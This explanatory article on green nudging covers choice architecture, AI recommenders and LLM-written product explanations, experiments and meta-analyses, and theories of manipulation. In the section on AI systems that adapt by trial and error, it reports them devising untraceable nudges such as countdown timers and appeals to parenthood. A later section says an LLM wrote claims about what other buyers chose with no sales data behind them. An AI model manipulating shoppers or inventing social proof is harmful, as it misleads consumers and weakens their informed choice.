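# AI Systems That Steer Consumers Toward Green Products: Nudging, Manipulation and Consent

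## Nudges, choice architecture and the AI systems that now design it

Green nudging means arranging a choice so that more people take the option that does less harm to the environment, while keeping every other option open. For example, some canteens put the vegetarian dish first in the line, and some power companies sign new customers up to a renewable tariff unless they ask for another. Online, software now does much of this arranging by determining which products buyers see, their order, how they are described and which options are preselected. Some shops, travel sites and makers of AI assistants use this to sell more of the greener products. Supporters value green nudging as a way to cut pollution without bans or taxes. Critics object that some of it is manipulation, though the definition of manipulation is disputed.

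### Choice architecture and the definition of a nudge

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged, described and preselected when someone chooses. It includes which products sit at eye level on a supermarket shelf, which result appears first on a web page, and which boxes on a form start out ticked. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that choice architecture is unavoidable, so it is pointless to object to nudging in general and reasonable to object only to particular nudges. Congiu and Moscati report in *A review of nudges* (2022) that some philosophers dispute that inference, because they find it less troubling to leave an accidental layout alone than to design one to influence people. Congiu and Moscati respond that this reasoning, taken strictly, would condemn every deliberate policy.

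In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defined a nudge as a change to choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria meets all these conditions.

Each part of the definition of a nudge excludes something. A shop that shuffles its product list at random for every visitor affects what people buy, but it is not nudging because nobody can predict which products will benefit. A ban is not a nudge because it removes an option. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (Hansen, 2016) recounts that when Michael Bloomberg, as mayor of New York, called his restriction on large soda cups a nudge, Thaler replied on Twitter that a ban was the opposite of one. A five-dollar tax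 on plastic bags is excluded because it changes incentives. A supermarket that moves its sweets to an obscure corner without changing their price is not nudging either, because customers have to go to some trouble to find them.

The wording doesn't rule out an electric shock, which changes no *economic* incentive, so Hansen, following the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, widens the clause to cover time, trouble, social sanctions and the like. It is also unclear how large a price change counts as "significant". Sunstein has called a five-cent charge for plastic bags a nudge, and Hansen asks at what price between five cents and five dollars such a charge stops being one.

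Hansen's own answer starts from another sentence in the 2008 book, which claims that a nudge influences "Humans" even though "Econs" would ignore it. An Econ is the imaginary chooser of textbook economics, who responds only to the available options, information about them and their own preferences. Suppose a researcher has $500 to persuade 500 people to fill in a survey. The researcher can pay each person a dollar or enter everyone in a draw for a $500 tablet computer. An Econ would value the two offers equally, but real people respond more readily to the draw. Hansen considers the prize an ordinary incentive and only the lottery format a nudge.

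The same test excludes plain factual information, since an Econ would use it too. Sunstein, however, counts information as a nudge. His later, broader definition covers anything that steers people but lets them go their own way, including satellite navigation. From here on, "nudge" has the 2008 meaning.

### What nudges act on

The contrast between Humans and Econs draws on a distinction between two kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate and takes concentration. A shopper recognises a logo with System 1 and works out ten years of electricity costs with System 2. Many nudges work through System 1. Congiu and Moscati give the example of a fake pothole painted on a road, which makes drivers slow down before they have thought about it. Other nudges, such as warning labels and reminders,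 work through System 2 by giving people something to consider.

Four techniques recur in green shopping. The best known is the default, the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. In *Automatically Green*, Sunstein and Reisch (2014) give three reasons why defaults work: people read a default as a recommendation, they put off the effort of changing it, and they measure gains and losses against it, with losses weighing more heavily. After Rutgers University made double-sided printing the default, its paper consumption fell by 44% over four years.

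Framing means presenting the same facts in different terms. Congiu and Moscati cite the economist Tatiana Homonoff, who found that a five-cent tax on disposable bags almost halved demand for them, while a five-cent bonus for using a reusable bag had no significant effect. In both cases, taking a disposable bag leaves a shopper five cents worse off than bringing a reusable one, but only the tax feels like a loss.

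Salience is how much something catches the eye. Amazon makes items more salient by marking them as discounted or as "Amazon's Choice". Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, doubt that this always fits the original idea of a nudge, because the highlighted item may not be the best one for the buyer.

A descriptive social norm is a statement about what other people in the same situation do, such as "most guests reuse their towels" or "most of your neighbours use less power than you". Such a statement can backfire. Sunstein and Reisch warn that environmentalists who lament how few people buy green energy draw attention to the norm they hope to change.

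### Who gains from a green nudge

A nudge is green when it is meant to reduce environmental harm. This definition doesn't specify who benefits. Economists distinguish internalities, which are harms a choice causes to the chooser's own future self, from externalities, which are harms it causes to other people.

Buying a light bulb can involve both internalities and externalities. In experiments that Sunstein and Reisch describe, participants chose between a compact fluorescent bulb, which cost $3 plus $11 of electricity per 10,000 hours, and an incandescent one, which cost 50 cents plus $49 of electricity. A buyer who looks only at the shelf price ends up spending more overall, which is an internality, and the extra electricity causes pollution, which is an externality. Steering that buyer to the fluorescent bulb therefore benefits both the buyer and the people affected by the pollution. Travel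 is a harder case. *Using Algorithmic Nudges to Save Energy and Water* (Beermann and Rieder, 2023) notes that flying is often faster than the train and sometimes cheaper, so a traveller whom a booking site steers onto the train may give up time and money to benefit strangers.

Researchers distinguish pro-self nudges, which serve the person nudged, from pro-social ones, which serve society. Thaler and Sunstein's justification for nudging, which they call libertarian paternalism, covers only the pro-self kind. They argue for steering people toward what would leave them better off by their own judgement, while leaving them free to refuse. A green nudge that makes its target slightly worse off needs a different defence, based on harm to others.

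A retailer that steers customers to a more expensive but more efficient refrigerator may raise its own profit while cutting their electricity bills and reducing pollution. Congiu and Moscati would call this a nudge. They exclude only cases where nobody but the nudger benefits, which they class as marketing.

### How software took over the design work

More than 23% of the world's retail sales now take place online, according to *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026). Much of what buyers see there comes from recommender systems, programs that predict which items a visitor will like and then select and rank them. Jesse and Jannach count both selecting and ranking as nudges, because a short selection hides the rest of the catalogue and a ranking gives some items a better position. They add that a system no longer preserves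 a person's freedom of choice if it filters an option out entirely for them. They also collected 87 nudging mechanisms from the research literature and found that researchers had tried only a small part of them in recommender systems.

Online shops choose page layouts by experimenting on live users. In an A/B test, a shop randomly splits its visitors between two versions of a page, compares the sales and keeps the version that sold more, without needing to know why it did better. With enough traffic, the shop can run such tests on defaults, badges and button colours all year round.

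Algorithms can use data about individuals to adjust choice architecture to each person and situation. Beermann and Rieder describe this as a change from static to dynamic choice architecture. They planned a field experiment in two Berlin residential buildings with around 1,500 apartments, where a phone app would turn smart-meter readings into feedback. The simplest version shows raw consumption, and others add an "eco-score" and information on carbon emissions. The tenants pay an all-inclusive rent and save no money by using less, so the nudge is almost purely pro-social.

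Sometimes no person designs the nudge. According to *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023), AI systems that learn by trial and error keep adapting to users' behaviour to meet the goal their operators set, and can arrive at nudges that nobody can clearly trace back to the original design. An operator might ask such a system only to raise low-emission products' share of sales, and later find that it was showing countdown timers to one group of customers and appeals to parenthood to another. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls personalised, constantly adjusting nudges like these "hypernudges".

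Language models now write the text too, whereas older systems mostly filled in fixed templates. Halimeh and colleagues had a model write a separate explanation for each recommended hotel or jar of instant coffee, tailored to the participant's stated preferences. Some explanations left sustainability out, while others disclosed it plainly, reframed it, or added a statement about what other people choose. The researchers also checked the output for accuracy, since language models can produce plausible but baseless claims. AI shopping assistants can combine selection, ranking and wording in one conversation. Sunstein uses the term "choice engine" for a tool that recommends what to choose based on a person's preferences.

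### Four designs in one online shop

The test cases from here on come from an invented online shop for household goods. Its managers want to sell more low-emission products and are considering four designs.

- Design A: a plain emissions figure beside each product, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.
- Design B: a green badge on every product with lower emissions than the median of its category.
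- Design C: a greener delivery option, preselected at checkout, that costs one euro more than standard delivery. One click switches to standard.
- Design D: a sentence, written by a language model, telling the visitor that most buyers like him or her chose the greener product.

Whether Design A is a nudge or just information depends on the disputed definition of a nudge. Sunstein would call it a nudge, but it is information by Hansen's test unless the size or position of the figure accounts for some of its effect.

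Design B starts from the same data but discards most of it. About half the products in any category will earn the badge, even in a category like patio heaters, and a shopper can respond to the colour without thinking about emissions. Sunstein and Reisch cite evidence that people choose a candy bar with a green label more often than one with a red label, even when both have the same calories.

Design D uses a social norm, which could influence buyers in more than one way. Congiu and Moscati discuss a similar message, that most of your peers have successfully quit smoking. A smoker might take it as evidence that quitting is easier than it seems, which would interest an Econ, or might want to fit in. Likewise, a buyer may take design D as a sign that the greener kettle is good, or may want to choose what others choose.

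Design C meets the requirement that a nudge not significantly change incentives, even though a buyer who overlooks the preselection pays a euro more. Greener delivery costs one euro more than standard delivery whichever box starts out ticked, so an Econ would make the same choice in either case. The tick steers real buyers towards the more expensive option, whereas a bag tax changes behaviour through the price. Adding a euro to *standard* delivery to put people off it would be an incentive, though a small one.

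In 1999 the German electricity supplier Energiedienst made a green tariff its default and offered customers a less green one that was about 8% cheaper. Sunstein and Reisch report that about 94% stayed with the default and 4.3% switched to the cheaper tariff. The default was also slightly cheaper than the previous tariff, which may have helped keep customers on it. Sunstein and Reisch treat costlier green defaults like this one as ordinary defaults and ask whether the benefits justify the expense.

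Design C less clearly meets the requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid. The click takes a second, but the buyer has to notice the box first. In a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution, people on lower incomes were more likely to stay at the high rate, and Sunstein and Reisch infer that costly green defaults may weigh most on the poor. Buyers may also leave the one-euro charge in place because it is small. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lowered the default winter temperature in its offices by one degree, most employees left it alone. When the default was two degrees lower, enough of them turned the heating back up that the average setting fell by less than it had with the one-degree change.

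Under the 2008 definition, design C still counts as a nudge if the box is easy to see and one click undoes it. Congiu and Moscati require that someone other than the nudger gain, and whether design C meets that condition depends on what the shop does with the euro. If the euro pays for an electric van, other people get cleaner air. If both kinds of parcel travel in the same diesel van and the shop keeps the money, design C belongs with the airline websites that Jesse and Jannach mention, which use the same techniques to sell passengers extras they do not need.

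## How far AI-written explanations, defaults and rankings shift green purchases

Design D, the sentence written by a language model, is the newest of the four designs. The coffee and hotel experiments by Halimeh and colleagues come closest to testing it. Other researchers have tested an energy label, a green sorting option, sponsored placement and a default on a food-delivery platform. Their results range from no measurable effect to a more than eightfold increase in greener choices.

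### Explanations for coffee and hotels

Halimeh and colleagues recruited 529 people through an online panel, 262 to choose an instant coffee and 267 to choose a hotel in Vienna. They told participants only that the study concerned decisions about recommendations, to avoid priming them to think about sustainability.

Each participant first selected the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a hotel pool, and ranked them by importance. A recommender system scored every item by how many of these features it had, giving more weight to those ranked higher. It then showed four items in random order, two of them greener than the others. All four matched the participant on the same top-ranked features, so none was a clearly better fit. The greener coffees carried a packaging claim, such as recyclable packaging, and the greener hotels held a certificate from an outside body, such as Green Key.

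Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote an explanation for each item as the participant waited. Every explanation had two sentences and at most 50 words. One sentence covered the match with the participant's preferences. For the two greener items, the other sentence depended on which of four groups the participant was in:

- The baseline group read only about preferences.
- The plain-disclosure group read that the item was also recommended for, say, its Green Key certification.
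- The framing group read about a benefit, for example that the certified hotel "actively reduces environmental harm".
- The social-norm group read about other customers, for example that "many guests booking in this area" had chosen the hotel for its certificate.

In the last three groups, the greener items also carried a sustainability badge. Participants then picked the item they would consider buying or booking in real life, but nobody paid for or received anything.

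| Explanation | Chose a greener item | Odds ratio against baseline (95% interval) | Rated difficulty of choosing, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only (baseline) | 51% | – | 3.60 |
| Plain disclosure | 54% | 1.08 (0.66 to 1.77) | 0.21 lower, not significant |
| Framing | 69% | 2.39 (1.43 to 3.99) | 0.84 lower |
| Social norm | 67% | 1.89 (1.14 to 3.15) | 0.40 lower |

The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who don't. A share of 51% gives odds of about 1.04 and a share of 69% gives about 2.23, so the odds ratio is roughly 2.1. The table's figure of 2.39 is higher because it comes from a model that adjusts for age, environmental values and other characteristics.

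With about 130 people per group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the 18-point gain from framing could be anywhere from 6 to 30 points. The effect of plain disclosure could be anything from a 9-point fall to a 15-point rise. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that merely disclosing sustainability information does not change choices, but their data support only the weaker claim that it did less than the other two wordings. Even that claim is borderline for the social norm wording, whose odds ratio against plain disclosure was 1.75, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.93.

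People in the plain-disclosure group had noticed the information, since they agreed about as strongly as the other two groups that the explanations used sustainability to justify recommendations. They also rated the explanations more useful than the baseline group did. The four items were equally good matches, and Halimeh and colleagues suggest that framing and norms worked because a stated benefit or a report of what others do gave people a quick way to decide. This would explain why they found the choice easier. Satisfaction with the choice was about the same in all four groups.

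Another possibility is that the framed sentences told people more. The researchers instructed the model to name the certificate in the plain version "without explaining it", so participants who had never heard of Green Key learned what it was for only if they were in the framing group. Even a fully rational consumer would respond to that information. The coffee results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since most people know what recyclable packaging is, and the researchers found no sign that the effects differed between coffee and hotels.

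In a pilot with 40 people, text without a badge had a much weaker effect, so the 69% and 67% reflect the wording and the badge together. The badge with a plain sentence moved choices by only three points, which is weak evidence for design B.

### Where the claims about other buyers came from

A shop that wants to copy the social-norm condition should know that Halimeh and colleagues mention no sales or booking records as a basis for its explanations. The prompt asked the model for "a concrete behavioral observation" about what similar customers "actually did", but the inputs the researchers describe are the participant's preferences and the item's attributes, including its packaging claim or certificate. One explanation told participants that customers had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging", but the product was a jar of coffee with a fictional brand name given by the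 researchers.

The accuracy audit checked only whether each statement about sustainability followed from the item's verified attribute, so a sentence could pass by naming the right certificate, whatever it claimed about other guests. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did the checking, and two researchers rechecked a sample by hand. The audit rated 99.2% of the explanations as supported. The other six overstated the attribute, for example by turning "recyclable" into a promise that the packaging would be recycled.

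The 67% therefore measures how people respond to a claim about other buyers that had no data behind it. A shop's actual sales records might show a smaller share of buyers choosing the greener product. In the baseline group, the two greener items together attracted 51% of choices, an average of about a quarter each. A shop could truthfully use design D's sentence only where most buyers had chosen the greener product.

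### An energy label for AI models

Disclosure had a far larger effect in another experiment, where the product was an AI model. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose one of two chatbots and then use it. Both had the same made-up name, but one had five stars for performance and the other had three. For 173 participants, the researchers added an energy grade in the style of the European Union's A-to-G appliance label. The five-star model got an F and the three-star model got a B.

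The share of people choosing the efficient three-star model rose from 4.7% without the grade to 39.3% with it, an increase of about 35 percentage points, or roughly eightfold. The odds ratio was higher, at 12.89 (interval 6.11 to 27.17), because it compares odds rather than shares. The effect is large, although the baseline was only nine people out of 192, and it was larger among people with stronger environmental attitudes.

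Several differences between the two experiments could explain why disclosure had a much larger effect here. Klesel and Messer graded both options, so participants saw an F on the model that nearly everyone would otherwise have picked, whereas the coffee and hotel shoppers read something good about two items and nothing bad about the others. British participants also knew the letter scale from fridges and washing machines. A grade also includes a judgement, unlike a certificate's name or a number of kilograms. The energy label is therefore closer to design B than to design A, although design B does not mark the worst products. Neither experiment tested an emissions figure on its own.

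Klesel and Messer also looked for moral licensing, in which people who have done one good thing feel entitled to be less careful afterwards. In this case, people who picked the efficient model might then use it more. Among participants who saw the grades, those who chose the efficient model sent a median of 4.5 prompts and the others sent 4. Average prompt length was also similar. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that their tests had at most a 12% chance of detecting differences that small, so licensing remains possible.

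People who chose the efficient model reported a median satisfaction of 5.33, against 6.00 for those who chose the other one, and they also rated its quality lower. Both names led to the same system, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expected a weaker model experienced one. The three stars probably created that expectation more than the energy grade did. Participants chose their own model, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups. A shop that presents its greener products as a sacrifice could run into the same problem, even if the products are just as good.

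### Sorting and sponsored placement

In both experiments described so far, the greener option cost the participant no money. In *Conscious Consumerism*, Horneber, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) made it cost slightly more. They gave 1,096 US residents 30 virtual dollars each to buy a white T-shirt in a mock online shop and paid out whatever was left at ten pence per virtual dollar. The shop had 15 shirts, three at each of five sustainability levels, shown as one to five green leaves. One-leaf shirts cost 15 to 17 virtual dollars and five-leaf shirts cost 27 to 29. The researchers also gave a conservation charity 30 pence for every leaf on the chosen shirt. Choosing the cheapest five-leaf shirt over the cheapest one-leaf shirt thus cost the participant £1.20 and earned the charity an extra £1.20.

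Every participant saw the leaves, so the experiment could not measure the leaves' effect. It tested three additions. One group could sort the shirts by sustainability. A second had the same option, but with sponsored shirts of medium to low sustainability fixed at the top of the page. A third had to say, before entering, whether they wanted the results sorted by sustainability. Horneber and colleagues call this last version a self-nudge because the shopper knowingly decides whether to switch it on.

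None of the additions significantly affected how sustainable the shirts people bought were. For the optional sort, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 37% rise in the odds of a greener purchase, so an effect as large as the one Halimeh and colleagues found for framing is unlikely. One reason the sort had no clear effect is that few people used it. Only 24.7% sorted by sustainability when they had to find the option themselves, and 21.4% did when sponsored shirts occupied the top of the page. When the shop asked people directly whether they wanted to sort this way, 76.6% said yes, but purchases still did not clearly change.

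Horneber and colleagues report a weak positive effect of the self-nudge among shoppers with low ethical motivation, once they control for people's motives for buying clothes. The result is fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the self-nudge did nothing, was 0.039, and it rose to 0.054 when they added gender to the model. The groups also differed in average age despite random assignment. More fundamentally, the coefficient for the self-nudge in their results table is negative. Ethical motivation has a positive coefficient in the same table and goes with greener purchases, so a negative coefficient would mean that the self-nudge went with *less* green purchases. It is safest to treat this result as no evidence in either direction.

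The findings on sponsored placement are somewhat reassuring for a shop that sells advertising and also wants its green labels to work. However, the mock shop had only 15 shirts, which buyers can look through in a minute. In a catalogue of thousands, the ranking determines which products most visitors see, so its effect on sales could be much larger.

### The "no cutlery" default

Participants in all three experiments knew they were in a study. *Reducing single-use cutlery with green nudges* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, instead used records from Eleme, the food-delivery platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. According to HKU Business School (2023), where He works, the data covered 197,062 randomly selected users in ten large cities from 2019 to 2021.

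New environmental rules in some cities led Alibaba to change its app there. A pop-up now required customers to choose how many sets of disposable cutlery they wanted, with none as the default. Customers who went without received "green points", which have no monetary value but can be saved up to have a real tree planted in a Chinese desert. The researchers compared these cities with others where the app had not changed. Before the change, the two groups had followed essentially the same trend.

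The share of an average customer's orders without cutlery rose by 20.1 percentage points, from 3.1%. HKU Business School correctly describes this as a 648% increase, but the figure is easy to misread, since customers still asked for cutlery with roughly 77% of their orders. Energiedienst's green electricity default, by comparison, kept about 94% of customers. This is probably because the pop-up interrupted every order and made people answer, whereas a household that ignored its supplier's letter stayed on the green tariff.

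The increase lasted through the period studied, and the platform had no measurable loss of orders. Older people responded more than younger ones: the increase was 30 to 34 points among the middle-aged and elderly, and 11.9 points among those aged 18 to 24. Wealthier users, judged by the value of their phones and the price of their meals, also responded more.

This is good evidence that the package as a whole worked, but it can't separate the effect of the default from those of the pop-up and the points, or show what would happen if the platform removed them. *Reducing Single-Use Cutlery in Food Delivery Industry by Social Norm Nudges* (He, 2025) is a registered follow-up trial that shows customers social-norm messages and later withdraws them to see whether the habit lasts.

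The package only partly resembles design C. A customer who overlooks the preset cutlery option gets no fork, a minor inconvenience at home, whereas overlooking design C's preselection costs a euro. The cutlery study shows that a green default can change behaviour in real transactions on a large scale, but not how many people would accept one that costs them money.

### The average size of nudge effects

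Individual studies, especially small ones, can mislead, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses. They usually measure effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. The best-known meta-analysis of nudging, by Mertens and colleagues in 2022, combined 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). At that size, about 67% of nudged people would do better than the average person who was not nudged, compared with 50% if the nudge did nothing. Klesel and Messer cite an average of 0.4 for environmental nudges from the same work, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.58.

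Averages like these are too high if journals mostly publish successful experiments. A small study of a weak nudge will usually find nothing significant and may go unpublished, but if by luck it finds a large effect, it gets published. Published small studies therefore overstate the effect much more than large studies, which are less subject to luck.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, analysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to change household energy use, travel, recycling and similar behaviour without payments or rules. Effects were smaller in larger studies. The average was 0.335 standard deviations in studies with fewer than 100 participants per group and 0.028 in those with more than 500. An effect of 0.028 would put only 51% of the treated people above the average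 of the untreated. Detecting it reliably takes about 40,000 observations, and fewer than half of the estimates from the largest studies had that many.

The researchers then ran several statistical models, each with a different assumption about how publication bias works, and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect across all 144 estimates was 0.093 before correction and zero after it, with an estimated 98.4% probability that the true average is exactly zero. The table below shows how the results differed by type of intervention, with positive numbers meaning greener behaviour. The last column gives the Bayes factor, which compares how well "no average effect" and "some average effect" predict the data. Values above 1 favour no effect.

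| Type of intervention | Estimates | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected *d* | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 53 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 29.5 |
| Social comparison | 32 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 7.21 |
| Nudges | 11 | 0.352 | 0.169 | 0.603 |

Design A is a form of information and design D is a form of social comparison. Neither information nor social comparison had a measurable average effect after Hardaker and colleagues corrected for bias. They classify "nudges" as a separate, much smaller category, which kept about half of its effect after the correction, although the evidence is weak and the interval runs from zero to 0.452.

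The zero average depends heavily on the assumption that larger effects in small studies are a sign of bias, because a model that assumes this received almost all the weight. Small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, for instance because their organisers can visit every household. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of this kind, the corrected average was 0.064 and the evidence favoured neither side. They acknowledge that part of their correction may reflect real differences between small and large studies.

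Few of these field studies resemble an online shop. Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues (2024), in *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?*, pooled 159 estimates from 67 studies of digital nudges, with more than a million observations. They too found strong publication bias and, after correcting for it, no significant average effect. Ixmeier and Kranz (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Promote Pro-Environmental Behaviour*, found an average effect of 0.32 on a scale close to Cohen's *d*. Their review also covers gamification and "boosting", so the two averages are not directly comparable, but any average not corrected for publication bias will be too high. The same caution applies to *Can AI-Driven Nudging Promote Sustainable Product Adoption on E-Commerce Platforms?*, a review that sorted 75 studies by theme and concluded that personalisation, green defaults and social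 proof significantly increase engagement in sustainable purchasing.

Some nudges can work even when the average effect is zero. Replication Index points out that a pooled figure is at best the centre of a wide spread, because the studies used different methods on different people. The cutlery default can have a large effect while many reminders and leaflets have none. Beermann and colleagues offer shops little help in predicting which nudges will work. Effects varied a great deal between studies, but neither the type of nudge nor whether it was personalised significantly explained the variation. Personalisation is supposed to be software's main advantage over a printed sign, but the pooled evidence on green nudges does not yet clearly support this.

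### From choices to purchases and emissions

In the coffee and hotel experiment, Halimeh and colleagues hid prices, real brands and customer ratings so that only the preferred features and the explanations could influence the choice. In a real shop, the greener kettle may cost fifteen euros more or have worse reviews, and an explanation that sways a choice between otherwise equal products may have little effect when prices differ. Participants also saw the explanations only once, whereas a customer who reads a similar sentence under every product each week may stop noticing it. Halimeh and colleagues warn that nudges often work much better in academic studies than when organisations deploy them at scale.

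An experiment that counts only which item people pick cannot show the full effect on emissions, because it misses extra purchases that an explanation prompts. Suppose an explanation moves 18 of 100 kettle buyers to a model that will cause ten kilograms less carbon dioxide over its life, saving 180 kilograms in total. If five other people replace working kettles because of the same explanation, and making each new one releases 20 kilograms, the saving falls to 80 kilograms.

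None of the experiments measured emissions. A recyclable jar is a poor guide to the footprint of the coffee inside it, and choosing the "efficient" chatbot in Klesel and Messer's study saved no energy because both chatbots ran on the same model. The cutlery study counted real orders, but converting them into waste was also difficult. HKU Business School estimates that the same changes across all of China would save 21.75 billion sets of cutlery a year, or 3.26 million tonnes of plastic. That is about 150 grams per set, which is very heavy for disposable cutlery.

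In a conference abstract with almost the same title as the *Science* paper, Pan, He and colleagues (2023) put the saving from the same number of sets at 20.4% of the plastic waste from food delivery and about 0.6% of China's municipal plastic waste. If 3.26 million tonnes were 0.6% of the total, China's cities would throw away more than 530 million tonnes of plastic a year, but HKU Business School's own figure for the whole world is a little over 400 million. A saving of one-tenth of 3.26 million tonnes would fit both the weight of a set and the percentages.

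## What makes an influence manipulative

In the coffee and hotel experiment, framing and social norms moved more people toward the greener product than a plain statement did. Some critics would say that such wording works by manipulating people. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with coercion, which removes options or penalises them, and with rational persuasion, which offers good reasons. Many everyday tactics fit neither category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists guilt trips, nagging, sulking and exaggeration, among others. Wearing a smart suit to a job interview also fits neither category, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A good definition therefore has to distinguish tactics like guilt trips from harmless ones like dressing well.

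Five definitions of manipulation matter most for green nudging. Some depend on what happens in the mind of the person influenced, and others on the attitude of whoever does the influencing.

### Influence that bypasses reason

One idea is that a manipulator gets around people's reasoning instead of engaging it. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, quotes the political theorist T. M. Wilkinson, who says manipulation "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". The clearest example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message flashes past too quickly to notice and the viewer buys a Coke without considering whether to. Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly far less powerful.

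*Danger of Slippery Slopes in Nudge Research* (Siipi, 2024) reports Hausman and Welch's 2010 view that nudges respond to weaknesses in how people make decisions, and also work by using them. *A Note on the Ethics of Nudges* (Naked Capitalism, 2016) summarises the charge as a loss of control over one's own preferences. A shopper who leaves a box ticked out of inertia has not weighed the delivery options, so the result reflects the shop's judgement rather than the shopper's.

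If manipulation literally had to bypass a person's reasoning, most ordinary manipulation wouldn't count. A teenager who nags for a new phone leaves the parent's reasoning intact, and a parent who gives in usually knows why. Some manipulators depend on their targets' ability to reason. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who uses biblical references so that religious voters will conclude that he is like them and vote for him. This works only if the voters can draw that inference.

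If "bypassing" reason means any influence other than rational argument, the definition covers too much. It would include wearing a suit to a job interview, or showing a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs to people who already know the risks. Philosophers could avoid this by counting some emotional appeals as rational, but they would then need a way to tell those appeals from manipulative ones, which the definition was supposed to provide.

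### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, explains that they mean influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. A fuller version of the definition, which Faraoni quotes, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how users make decisions.

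This definition fits personalised websites well. Susser imagines a cafeteria laid out differently for every person who walks in. No real cafeteria could do this, but a website can. A visitor who sees only one version of a page cannot tell what others see.

Some manipulation is open, however. Guilt trips, for example, can be obvious to their targets. Klenk describes Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, yet she begins to doubt her decision.

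Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues would think of the car. If the buyer spots the tactic, Susser and his co-authors would have to say that the salesman only attempted manipulation. Klenk thinks that this puts too much of the burden on victims, and that it would encourage governments to educate consumers when they ought to restrict sellers.

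A variant of this view requires only that the manipulator hides their motive. Siipi notes that environmentally motivated designers sometimes present their nudges as advice about health or money. Conversely, if the shop's managers preselect "greener delivery" mainly to collect the extra euro, they mislead buyers about their motive even though everyone can see the box. The variant still does not cover the nagging teenager, whose motive is obvious.

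### Influence that works by causing mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle has argued since 1996 that manipulators try to make people's mental states fall short of the standards for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. Noggle's model manipulator is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leads Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of adultery.

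*Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (Noggle, 2018) considers which nudges are manipulative in this sense. According to Siipi, Noggle counts a salience nudge as innocent if it brings the prominence of a fact closer to its real importance, and as manipulative if it moves the two further apart. Printing a refrigerator's ten-year electricity cost in large type is innocent by this test, because the cost matters and buyers tend to overlook it. A flashing "only 2 left" beside a model that the shop restocks every day is manipulative.

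Noggle considers it manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food where people will see it first, although this is the standard example of a harmless nudge. He reasons that the arrangement makes some dishes easier to choose without drawing attention to anything that makes them better. He calls it a minor and well-meaning form of trickery, and thinks it may be excusable, particularly in a school or hospital, where people expect some encouragement to eat well.

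Applying Noggle's salience test requires a view on how much a fact matters. Suppose a shop highlights that one kettle will cause ten kilograms less carbon dioxide than another. In his earlier work, Noggle judged this by the influencer's own standard, so managers who sincerely believe that ten kilograms should weigh heavily in the choice would pass. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard. A buyer who cares only about price would presumably want the shop to go by the buyer's priorities. People who disagree about climate change can therefore apply the same test to the same page and reach opposite verdicts.

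Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for theories that define manipulation as trickery, because they need not mislead anyone. Noggle, in *Manipulation* (2025), deals with them by defining manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. The mistake can be akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who believes that buying their teenager a phone is a bad idea, but does it anyway to end the nagging, makes this kind of mistake. But a parent who calmly decides that peace and quiet are worth the price of a phone makes no obvious mistake, even if the teenager nagged in the same way.

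### Failing to engage deliberation

Cass Sunstein proposed in 2016 that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he describes manipulation as often, though not always, a kind of trickery that treats people as "tools or fools", and accepts that no definition captures every case.

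To illustrate, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative opening to a book on manipulation. The result promised readers forbidden secrets and warned them there would be no turning back. It appealed to their curiosity but told them nothing that would help them decide whether to read on. Sunstein also discusses "sludge", his term for friction that companies can use to keep people from leaving, such as a tedious procedure for cancelling a subscription.

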